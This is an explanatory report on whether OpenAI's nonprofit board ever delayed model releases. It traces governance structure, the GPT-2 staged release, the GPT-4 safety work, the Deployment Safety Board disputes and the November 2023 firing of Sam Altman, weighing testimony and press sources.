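# Whether OpenAI's nonprofit board ever restrained its pace of deployment

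## What the board could do and what would count as restraint

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A charity controls it, and the charity's directors (the nonprofit board) owe their legal duty to the public mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Investors have supplied most of the money, but on paper their interests come second to the mission. So a handful of people with no duty to maximise profit could, in principle, hold back a model that they thought unsafe, whatever the company stood to earn from it.

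### The charity and the company beneath it

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to work for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and that its backers had committed $1 billion. Donors ultimately gave $130.5 million, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees.

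The founding certificate that OpenAI filed in Delaware that month gave the charity's purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution" of AI technology for the public's benefit. Distribution was therefore part of the mission from the start. A director could favour a quick release without neglecting the mission, but one who wanted to wait had to argue that waiting served the public better.

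By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than they could raise in donations. They set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which they called a "capped-profit" company. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019), so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

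The charity's board controlled OpenAI's businesses through ordinary partnership law, as *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains. In a limited partnership, the limited partners put in money and the general partner runs the business. OpenAI's general partner was a small company wholly owned by the charity. That company also managed OpenAI LLC, a further subsidiary in which Microsoft held a minority stake. The charity's board therefore directed both businesses, however the profits were split. Investors agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns, and the agreement for the Microsoft-backed subsidiary advised them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation."

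Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to Ebrahim in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. For its largest investment, in January 2023, it negotiated a right to almost half of OpenAI's financial returns up to a set limit, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023). It got no board seat, although Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025) notes that lead investors in startups normally insist on one. Microsoft pressed for a non-voting observer seat only after the board fired Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and gave it up in July 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024). Microsoft could still have influence without a vote, because much of its investment took the form of cloud computing,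 which OpenAI needed to train and run its models.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### The Charter and the promise to stop competing

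In 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI also promised in it that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. People have come to call this promise stop-and-assist. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

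The 2019 papers gave the Charter some legal weight by making its aims the subsidiary's first obligation. But the promise is hard to apply because someone has to judge whether a rival shares OpenAI's values, how careful it is and how close it is to AGI. The Charter names nobody to make those judgments and leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements." The promise also concerns competition rather than the release of any one product. OpenAI could delay a dangerous chatbot when no rival was near AGI, and it could in theory help a rival while still selling its own older models.

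Elsewhere the Charter points towards speed. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A board could therefore cite the Charter to justify either holding a model back or shipping it.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, lists five principles for the company and does not repeat the promise. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. Altman did write that he expected periods of working with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." That statement is looser than the 2018 wording because it has no trigger and no commitment to stop competing. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

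### The board's powers before November 2023

The charity adopted its bylaws in January 2016, and a copy is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's charity regulator. On paper, the directors had about as much power as a board can have. All of the charity's activities came under their "ultimate direction." They elected new directors and could remove any director or officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause. Any two directors could call a special meeting at 48 hours' notice, and each director could inspect the charity's books and records. Through the general partner, the board could also direct the subsidiary, and could legally have ordered it not to release a model. Fan and Nguyen, citing an older version of OpenAI's website, describe a more unusual power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, a technology that Microsoft's licences would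 not cover.

These rules may have changed before the board used them. The 2016 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, and OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so the directors had presumably amended at least that clause.

No one outside the board could vote the directors out. The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* described the board as "answerable only to itself," which is nearly right. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could go to court to enforce the directors' duty to the charitable purpose, but court action is a slow way to resolve a dispute about a product launch planned for the next month.

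The board lacked procedures for using its powers week by week. The bylaws contain no clause on product releases and require only one board meeting a year. They make the president, as chief executive, responsible for both running the organisation and presiding over the board's meetings. They also protect directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them. This is standard and sensible, but it means that a director could do everything the law required while learning about the company only from the people the board was supervising. The staff were not an independent check either. From 2019 the subsidiary employed most of them, about 100 people at the time, including the safety researchers, so anyone well placed to warn the directors about a model was likely to work for the chief executive.

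Helen Toner, who joined the board in 2021 and voted to fire Altman, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2024) that he had withheld information from the board for years, and that she and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated the point about ChatGPT under oath in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner is a party to the dispute, so her account of Altman's motives needs some caution. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, gave similar testimony that the board heard nothing about the launch beforehand, though she has close ties to Musk.

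Altman told Congress in May 2023 that a majority of OpenAI's directors were independent. By November there were six directors, and the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* counted three of them as senior executives. Under the 2016 voting rule, with all six present, the other three could not pass anything unless an executive joined them. Directors with a financial stake could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. A dispute over a lucrative release might have qualified as such a conflict and changed the count.

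Fan and Nguyen conclude that the board lacked strong tools for checking a dominant chief executive. That seems fair in practice, but the directors could legally have passed a resolution requiring their approval before every major release, or hired an adviser to test models for them. The board gained an explicit veto over releases only later. Until then, its clearest tool was dismissing the chief executive, a drastic step if the aim was to delay a product. Aprill and colleagues write that even carefully designed structures are "for naught" unless directors carry out their duties.

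### A test for restraint

People who argue about whether the board "worked" often mean different things by it, so this report uses a stricter definition. The board counts as having restrained deployment if it or one of its committees delayed or cancelled a planned release, the release would otherwise have gone ahead, and the delay was long enough to matter. A pause in training can meet the same conditions.

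A delay is "long enough to matter" if something of consequence happened because of it, such as engineers repairing a safeguard or outside testers finishing work that the original date would have cut short. The threshold cannot be a fixed number of days, because software launches often slip by a week for routine reasons.

Five questions need separate answers, because a yes to one is often taken for a yes to the next.

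1. Did the board have the power to stop the release? Bylaws, contracts and company policies can settle this.
2. Did it have the information? A director who learns of a launch from social media cannot object beforehand, whatever the bylaws allow.
3. Did it use the power? Receiving a briefing is not using it. Setting a condition or refusing consent is.
4. Did a date move? The board might object and lose, or attach a condition that the company could meet without any delay.
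5. Did the overall pace change? A company can release one model a month late and the next one on schedule, or put the same capability into a different product.

The fifth requires more than restraint, because a board could fully restrain a single release, for good reasons, and the company could still be deploying just as fast a year later.

Suppose OpenAI plans to release a model on 1 March but releases it on 1 April. It may have had too few servers, the chief executive may have agreed to the safety staff's request for another round of tests, or a board committee may have refused to allow the release until engineers fixed a fault. In each case, the public would see the same launch date and quite possibly the same press release about taking the time to get it right, but the internal documents would differ.

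| Evidence | Too few servers | Staff want more tests | Committee orders a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedules from February | Date moves after a hardware forecast | Date moves after poor test results | Date stays at 1 March until the committee meets |
| Key message | Infrastructure team to chief executive | Safety team to chief executive | Committee to chief executive, with a vote in the minutes |
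| What ends the wait | More servers come online | Tests finish and executives approve | Committee accepts the fix |
| Likely date without the board | 1 April | 1 April | 1 March |

Only the last column shows restraint, and the bottom row is the hardest to fill in. Suppose the committee ordered a month's delay, but the servers would not have been ready before 25 March anyway. The board would then have caused only a week of the delay. Or suppose executives decided on 20 February to postpone the launch, and the committee approved the new date two days later. The minutes would record a vote for delay, but the vote would have changed nothing. The order of events therefore matters a great deal, and a statement that the board "reviewed" a release is little evidence of the board's effect.

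In an intermediate case, staff might run the extra tests because they expect the committee to ask for them. The delay can count as restraint if the board had earlier adopted a rule requiring such tests, because the rule was an act of the board. It falls outside the definition if staff were only guessing what the directors wanted, even though the board's existence had an effect. Such influence leaves almost no trace, so any count of proven cases will miss it.

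Boards also work in private. Under the 2016 bylaws, the minutes went into the corporate records, which were open to directors but not to the public. The charity's annual tax filings are public, but they cover its mission, activities and finances, and would not normally show who argued for holding back a model. Most of what outsiders know comes from company statements, press leaks, agreements with regulators and court testimony.

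So a missing record of a delay does not prove that there was none. How strongly it counts against a delay depends on how likely a real one was to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the board delayed a release in a given year. If three in ten such delays would become public, the lack of a record lowers that chance only to about 41 percent. If nine in ten would, it lowers the chance to about 9 percent. The lack of a record is therefore weak evidence against a delay in a year when no director spoke publicly, and much stronger evidence once lawyers have questioned former directors under oath about what the board did.

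## Releases from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Turbo, 2019 to 2023

### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it. A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had learned from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

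OpenAI said people could misuse such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or produce spam cheaply. For that reason, it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but set no date for releasing the full model.

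By May OpenAI was calling its approach "staged release". It would publish one size of the model, give people time to study the effects, and then publish the next.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version public | What OpenAI said about the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could help people deceive or abuse others at scale |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first version but much less so than the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
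| August | 774 million | Research with partners was under way, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous version's |

(OpenAI first gave the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later restated them.)

Outside researchers studied GPT-2 during the nine months before its full release. In its August update, OpenAI reported a Cornell study in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. Cornell later gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI saw the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute of International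 Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

The work on detection went less well. OpenAI had said in August that a useful detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. If one article in a hundred is synthetic and a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both synthetic and human-written articles, about five in six of the articles it flags will be human-written. In November OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output. The company admitted that this rate was too low for the detector to be used on its own, but still released the model along with the detector.

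The delay was long enough to matter, but it offered less protection as others caught up. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 in August, as DeepLearning.AI's newsletter recounts in *How to Share Dangerous AI*. Other groups had released larger models by November. OpenAI still kept to its schedule because it wanted to give later developers an example of a complete staged release.

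Seven people signed the February announcement of the delay: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director of the nonprofit. The signers also thanked Greg Brockman and Tasha McCauley, both directors, for comments on drafts. At least three directors therefore knew about the decision before the public did, including McCauley, who had joined the board only in November 2018 and did not work for the company.

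The board had better information about GPT-2 than it would have about some later releases. But commenting on a draft is not the same as deciding whether to release a model, and OpenAI's three posts on GPT-2 contain no mention of a board decision. The researchers designed the experiment, decided what evidence would count and chose when to release the next larger model. They would probably have held the model back under any board that did not overrule them.

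The OpenAI Charter predicted in 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce what OpenAI published. OpenAI later quoted the Charter, and one could argue that the board acted through it. But the prediction did not require OpenAI to delay any release, so releasing GPT-2 in February 2019 would not have violated it.

OpenAI also gave up little by delaying GPT-2. In February 2019 it had no commercial product built on the model, and it did not announce its capped-profit company until the following month. The delay is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers were willing to wait when they had little to lose. We can learn almost nothing from it about what the directors would have done against management's wishes, because no such conflict arose.

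### The later argument about GPT-2

In March 2025 OpenAI reinterpreted the episode in a post called *How we think about safety and alignment*. It described two ways AGI might arrive. In one, a single model suddenly leaps to human-like intelligence, so developers can prepare only by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. In the other, which OpenAI now preferred, progress is continuous and a company learns about safety by releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

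Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, publicly objected. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. He added that none of the caution was based on the idea of a sudden leap to AGI. He also thought OpenAI's new account set a burden of proof that would require staff to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone listened to them. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

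The 2019 posts support Brundage's account of the motive. They raise concerns about spam, fake news and impersonation, and the reasoning would hold just as well if AGI were impossible. Brundage helped write the posts and had a reputation to defend, but anyone can check his account against the text.

Whether the caution was excessive is harder to settle. Some academics said at the time that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and a few suspected a publicity stunt. The lack of serious misuse by November 2019 is only weak evidence that an immediate release would have been safe, because the public did not have OpenAI's full model for almost all of that period.

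Neither side said the nonprofit board had played a role. They were arguing about what OpenAI's staff had believed, which fits the evidence that staff made the decision. Relying on staff had a weakness, though, because they could leave. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark left around the end of 2020 and founded a competitor, Anthropic, and Brundage left in 2024. If the board had turned the GPT-2 experiment into a standing rule, the rule would have remained in place after they left.

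### GPT-3 behind a waiting list

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper at the end of May 2020. Two weeks later it began offering the model to selected customers through an application programming interface (API). Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's continuation, but did not get a copy of the model.

When OpenAI launched the API, it gave three reasons for selling access to the model instead of publishing it, as it had eventually done with GPT-2. Revenue would pay for research, few outsiders had the equipment or expertise to run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off abusive customers, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. It kept a waiting list until November 2021, when it said progress on safeguards had allowed it to open the service to developers in supported countries without a wait.

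Many developers therefore waited up to 17 months. Not all of that delay can be counted as caution, because a company might keep a model on its own servers to charge for it as well as to prevent misuse. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, did not face the same limits. OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020, which allowed Microsoft to build the model into its own products.

OpenAI presented the private test and the later opening as its own product decisions. Neither announcement described a condition set by the nonprofit board or a date the board had moved. The directors may have discussed the plan, and one would expect a board to discuss a licence to the main investor. But the published explanation gives no sign that management had planned to open the service sooner.

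### The seven months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In the system card, a safety document published with the model, OpenAI said it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. It had engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model for dangerous behaviour (red teaming). OpenAI reported that the finished version was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content.

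The seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release are the strongest case before Sam Altman's firing of OpenAI holding back a commercially valuable model while it worked on safety. Nobody outside the company can say how much of that time was due to caution, because a newly trained model also needs further tuning before it is pleasant to use, and a large launch needs servers. Some of the same work makes a model both safer and more useful. If GPT-4 could not have been ready for customers before January anyway, safety work delayed it by perhaps two months rather than seven.

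Some of the public also used GPT-4 up to five weeks before OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Microsoft had opened a preview of a new chatbot in its Bing search engine on 7 February, and it confirmed on 14 March that the chatbot ran on GPT-4.

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters how different ways of releasing it might speed up competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce this acceleration, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March without the extra delay and published the forecasters' predictions in the system card.

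OpenAI had written its fear of a race into the Charter, so that forecast was clearly a matter for the directors. Yet OpenAI did not record in the system card whether anyone had shown them the forecast, and it did not attribute the six months of work or the decision to stop waiting to the nonprofit board. Altman did brief the board that winter on planned additions to GPT-4. Unless minutes or emails show that a director asked for more time, the most likely explanation is that management and researchers chose this delay too.

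### ChatGPT and the uninformed directors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while it was still testing GPT-4. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in February 2023 that some executives had feared rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready, so they had staff prepare one within weeks using an older model. If his report is right, competition led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner.

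Helen Toner's statement that the board learned of the launch on Twitter must refer to the directors who did not work at OpenAI, the only ones who could have given an independent opinion. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also sat on the board, but they helped to run the company, so they cannot have learned of it that way.

In the deposition that the Daily Journal reported, Toner said, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things." She had earlier told an interviewer that Altman always had an innocuous explanation when directors raised a concern (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Each omission alone seemed too small to act on.

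OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner, but two members of its new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, answered Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. Taylor and Summers, who had not been directors in 2022, addressed how important the launch was but did not say that anyone had told the outside directors beforehand.

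Their point has some merit. OpenAI called ChatGPT a low-key research preview, and few people inside the company expected it to become a huge success. Developers could already buy access to similar technology. Chief executives do not normally ask the board's permission to put a new interface on an existing product.

ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and set off the commercial race that OpenAI had feared when it wrote its Charter. Its conversational interface, free to anyone with an account, changed who used the technology and how many people did. If the board had asked to hear only about new models, it would have missed the most consequential release in the company's history. The directors would have needed a rule that also covered new products and new groups of users.

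The directors probably would not have delayed ChatGPT if they had known about the launch beforehand. Toner testified that the board's main concerns before the firing were Altman's leadership and his dealings with investors, not ChatGPT's safety, according to the Business Insider account in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. In November 2022 the directors would have heard about a free preview of an eight-month-old model, with no warning that it would transform the industry. The episode clearly shows that they lacked information, but it is much weaker evidence that this changed the launch date.

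### The Deployment Safety Board

Before some releases, OpenAI's models went through a formal review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft staff. The nonprofit board did not run this review. Microsoft said in its AI safety policies, published in October 2023, that the two companies had set up the process in 2021 and had used it for several models, including GPT-4.

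The companies agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review by the DSB. When a model reached one of them, staff assembled a file on how they had identified, measured and reduced its risks, with results from adversarial testing and sometimes from outside evaluators. The DSB examined the file before the model's first release, or before one of the companies put it into a further product. Reviews of further products mattered because a model that is acceptable as a writing aid may be more dangerous once it can search the web or take actions for a user.

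Microsoft did not explain in that description who had a vote, what would happen if the companies disagreed, or whether the DSB had ever refused a release. It also did not mention any duty to report to the charity's directors. Toner said in her deposition that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's live coverage for The Verge (2026). She also said that making AI models was more like alchemy than chemistry, so there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety.

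If the DSB ordered a delay, that would not by itself count as restraint by the directors, but the DSB could still have helped them. Outside directors are unlikely to be able to judge a technical file themselves, though they can ask whether the reviewers have approved it. That works only if they get a truthful answer, and three disputes in 2022 and 2023 were about whether they did.

### The test in India

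In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the DSB had reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved OpenAI's technology, then confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. Microsoft also acknowledged that the DSB had approved the test only afterward.

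Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had skipped the review, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's 2025 summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In Hagey's account, one of the outside directors learned this from an employee in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Altman and Brockman had been in the meeting and had not mentioned it.

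Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that she did not think the model used in the India test had itself posed a great risk, TechCrunch reported on 7 May. Her opinion carries weight because Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness, and a more alarming answer would have better supported their case. She criticized OpenAI in other ways, telling the jury that it had become less focused on research and more on commercial products while she worked there.

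If Campbell is right, the breach probably did little direct harm. Still, it was a failure of restraint, since some users got an unreleased model before the required review. It also showed a limit on the nonprofit board's power. The directors had no authority over Bing, so once Microsoft had a copy of the model, they depended on a contract and on Microsoft's willingness to follow a joint procedure.

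It is unclear when Altman learned of the test and whether he could have stopped it. The criticism of him is only that he spent hours with the directors without mentioning a breach of the main safety procedure for OpenAI's most advanced model. If they had been told promptly, they could have demanded that Microsoft stop the test, or insisted on stricter terms before OpenAI handed over the next model. Nobody has described the board doing either after it found out.

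### Three enhancements and one approval

That winter Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Toner later learned the DSB had approved only one. Hagey reports that Toner found out by asking for proof.

Altman may have lied, or he may have misremembered where each review stood. Reviews of several features can run in parallel, and a busy chief executive could mistake a favourable discussion for an approval. One wrong statement is not enough to tell which happened. Either way, the directors could not rely on his summary and would have to check the paperwork themselves.

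In this case, unlike the other two, a director checked a safety claim. Toner asked for evidence and found that the claim was wrong. She did not need technical expertise or a new legal power to do this. From then on, the board could have asked for the DSB's decisions in writing before each release.

The public accounts describe no effect on the product. Toner may have made the company hold back the other two enhancements until the DSB had finished reviewing them, which would be a small case of restraint. The features may also have been months from launch anyway, or the company may have released them on the original schedule after a late approval. Hagey's account is about whether Altman told the truth, so it does not settle which of these happened.

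### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle much longer texts, at its developer conference on 6 November 2023. Its executives had disagreed beforehand about whether the model needed to go through the DSB.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her broader complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another.

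If reviews depended on capability thresholds, someone had to decide whether a cheaper variant of a reviewed model needed a new review, and a lawyer might reasonably have said that it did not. The accusation is that Altman attributed this opinion to Jason Kwon, the head of the legal department, when Kwon did not hold it.

Sutskever included the episode in a 52-page memo about Altman that he sent to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, in autumn 2023. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". But in a deposition on 1 October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He also said that he had once thought he knew whether Altman opposed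 the review, but realised in hindsight that he had not known.

Sutskever was repeating what Murati had told him, so the two are not independent witnesses. He fully believed her account at the time, but said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters. Murati's sworn testimony is stronger because she described a conversation she took part in, though Kwon's own testimony about what he told Altman would be better still.

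Witnesses and lawyers have also given different impressions of whether the model was reviewed. TokenFeed, a website that summarises AI news, reported that Murati contacted Kwon and then made sure that GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB anyway. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it without a safety review, according to a court report in the Piedmont Exedra, a local Californian newspaper. When Molo put this to David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

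Schizer was answering a hypothetical question and had no knowledge of the events, so his answer is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. TokenFeed is a weak source, but its version fits Murati's position as the executive in charge of technology, who could send the model to the reviewers whatever Altman had told her. Altman's conduct is less serious if he only tried to avoid a review than if OpenAI released the model without one, but the directors play no part in the decision in either version.

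In video testimony that the court heard on the same day as Campbell's, McCauley accused Altman of misleading others about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed an internal safety review, which she described as part of a "culture of lying". When she joined the board, she had been cautiously optimistic about its nonprofit structure, which was designed to resist pressure from investors. But that structure depended on executives keeping the directors informed, and she had come to doubt what Altman was telling them.

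Her point explains why a dispute over one product variant alarmed the directors. If Altman would misreport a lawyer's opinion to his own chief technology officer, they had little reason to trust his reports about reviews they had never seen. But none of the testimony describes a board vote on GPT-4 Turbo, a request to postpone it or a change to its launch date. If Murati did insist on a review, an executive enforced the safety procedure, and the DSB finished in time for the conference.

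The directors could have barred further model releases until they had written proof of a review. Instead, they considered who should run the company, and on 17 November, eleven days after OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, they fired Altman.

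## Why the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023

The directors' explanations, a law firm's review and sworn testimony mostly suggest that OpenAI's board fired Altman because the directors thought he was misleading them. They could not supervise the company if they could not believe its chief executive. People often say instead that the board fired him for releasing AI too fast, which would make the firing its boldest attempt to restrain the company. Safety still played a part, because some of what the directors thought he had misreported concerned safety reviews.

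### The vote and the stated reason

Brockman chaired the six-member board, which also included Altman and Sutskever. Its independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* dates the vote to 16 November, the day before the announcement. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to fire Altman and also removed Brockman from the board.

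The independent directors could not have fired Altman without Sutskever's vote. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he got one only after several directors left in quick succession. The timing of the firing is therefore weak evidence that the board was reacting to the products OpenAI was launching that month.

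In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors' work. It named Mira Murati, who already led research, product and safety, as interim chief executive. The statement mentioned the mission and the OpenAI Charter but contained no criticism of any release.

Two days later, all four directors signed a memo to staff. They wrote, still without giving examples, that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company as their mandate required, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald as *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023).

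### Where the slowdown story came from

With so little information, outsiders guessed at the board's reasons. Bloomberg cited an unnamed source who said Altman and the board had disagreed about commercialisation, safety and the speed of development, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good, and many people in it worry about AI catastrophe.

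On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear wrote that night that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", though he had himself publicly supported a "slowdown" of work on advanced AI. He said he had checked the reason for the firing before accepting the job, and that he would not have taken it "without board support for commercializing our awesome models." Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) printed his post in full.

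The word "specific" leaves room for a general worry about safety, as some readers pointed out, but Shear said in the same sentence that the board's reasoning was "completely different from that." His word alone does not settle the matter, because he had known the directors' side for about a day and wanted to calm customers and staff. His remark about commercialisation is harder to dismiss, because if the directors had fired Altman to slow the business down, they would have had to mislead the man they were hiring to run it.

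Sutskever's deposition contains better evidence for the slowdown story. He recalled that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy about it," but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

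A merger would have ended the race between two leading developers, much like the outcome OpenAI had in mind when it promised in its Charter to stop competing. But these talks came after the vote, when OpenAI urgently needed a leader, and Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. The talks suggest that some directors would have accepted a very different future for OpenAI, though they are weak evidence that the directors fired Altman to bring it about.

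There was also a rumour about a research project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Reuters reported on 22 November that, before the firing, researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The system could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems. According to Hetzner, Toner has since disputed that a technical advance frightened the directors. She did not mention one when she listed her reasons for the firing under oath. Later press reports said the project had continued under the name Strawberry. OpenAI released it in September 2024 as o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

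### Sutskever's memo and Murati's evidence

Sutskever's 52-page memo is the best surviving guide to what the independent directors read before they voted. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He had already told the directors this in person, and they had asked for screenshots to support it. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever believed the board should fire Altman.

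OpenAI's lawyer took Sutskever through several parts of the memo during his deposition. One concerned the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. The others were about how Altman managed people:

- He had told Sutskever and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- He had retaliated subtly against Murati after she gave him critical feedback.
- Before Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic, he had asked to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor refused.
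- He had lost his previous job, running the startup investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour.

An executive who wanted OpenAI to release models twice as fast could have made every one of those four complaints.

Sutskever checked few of these claims. The Y Combinator story came from Murati, who attributed it to another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. When the lawyer asked why he had not spoken to other people named in the memo, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested that the directors interview two more colleagues, and he did not know whether they had done so. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters."

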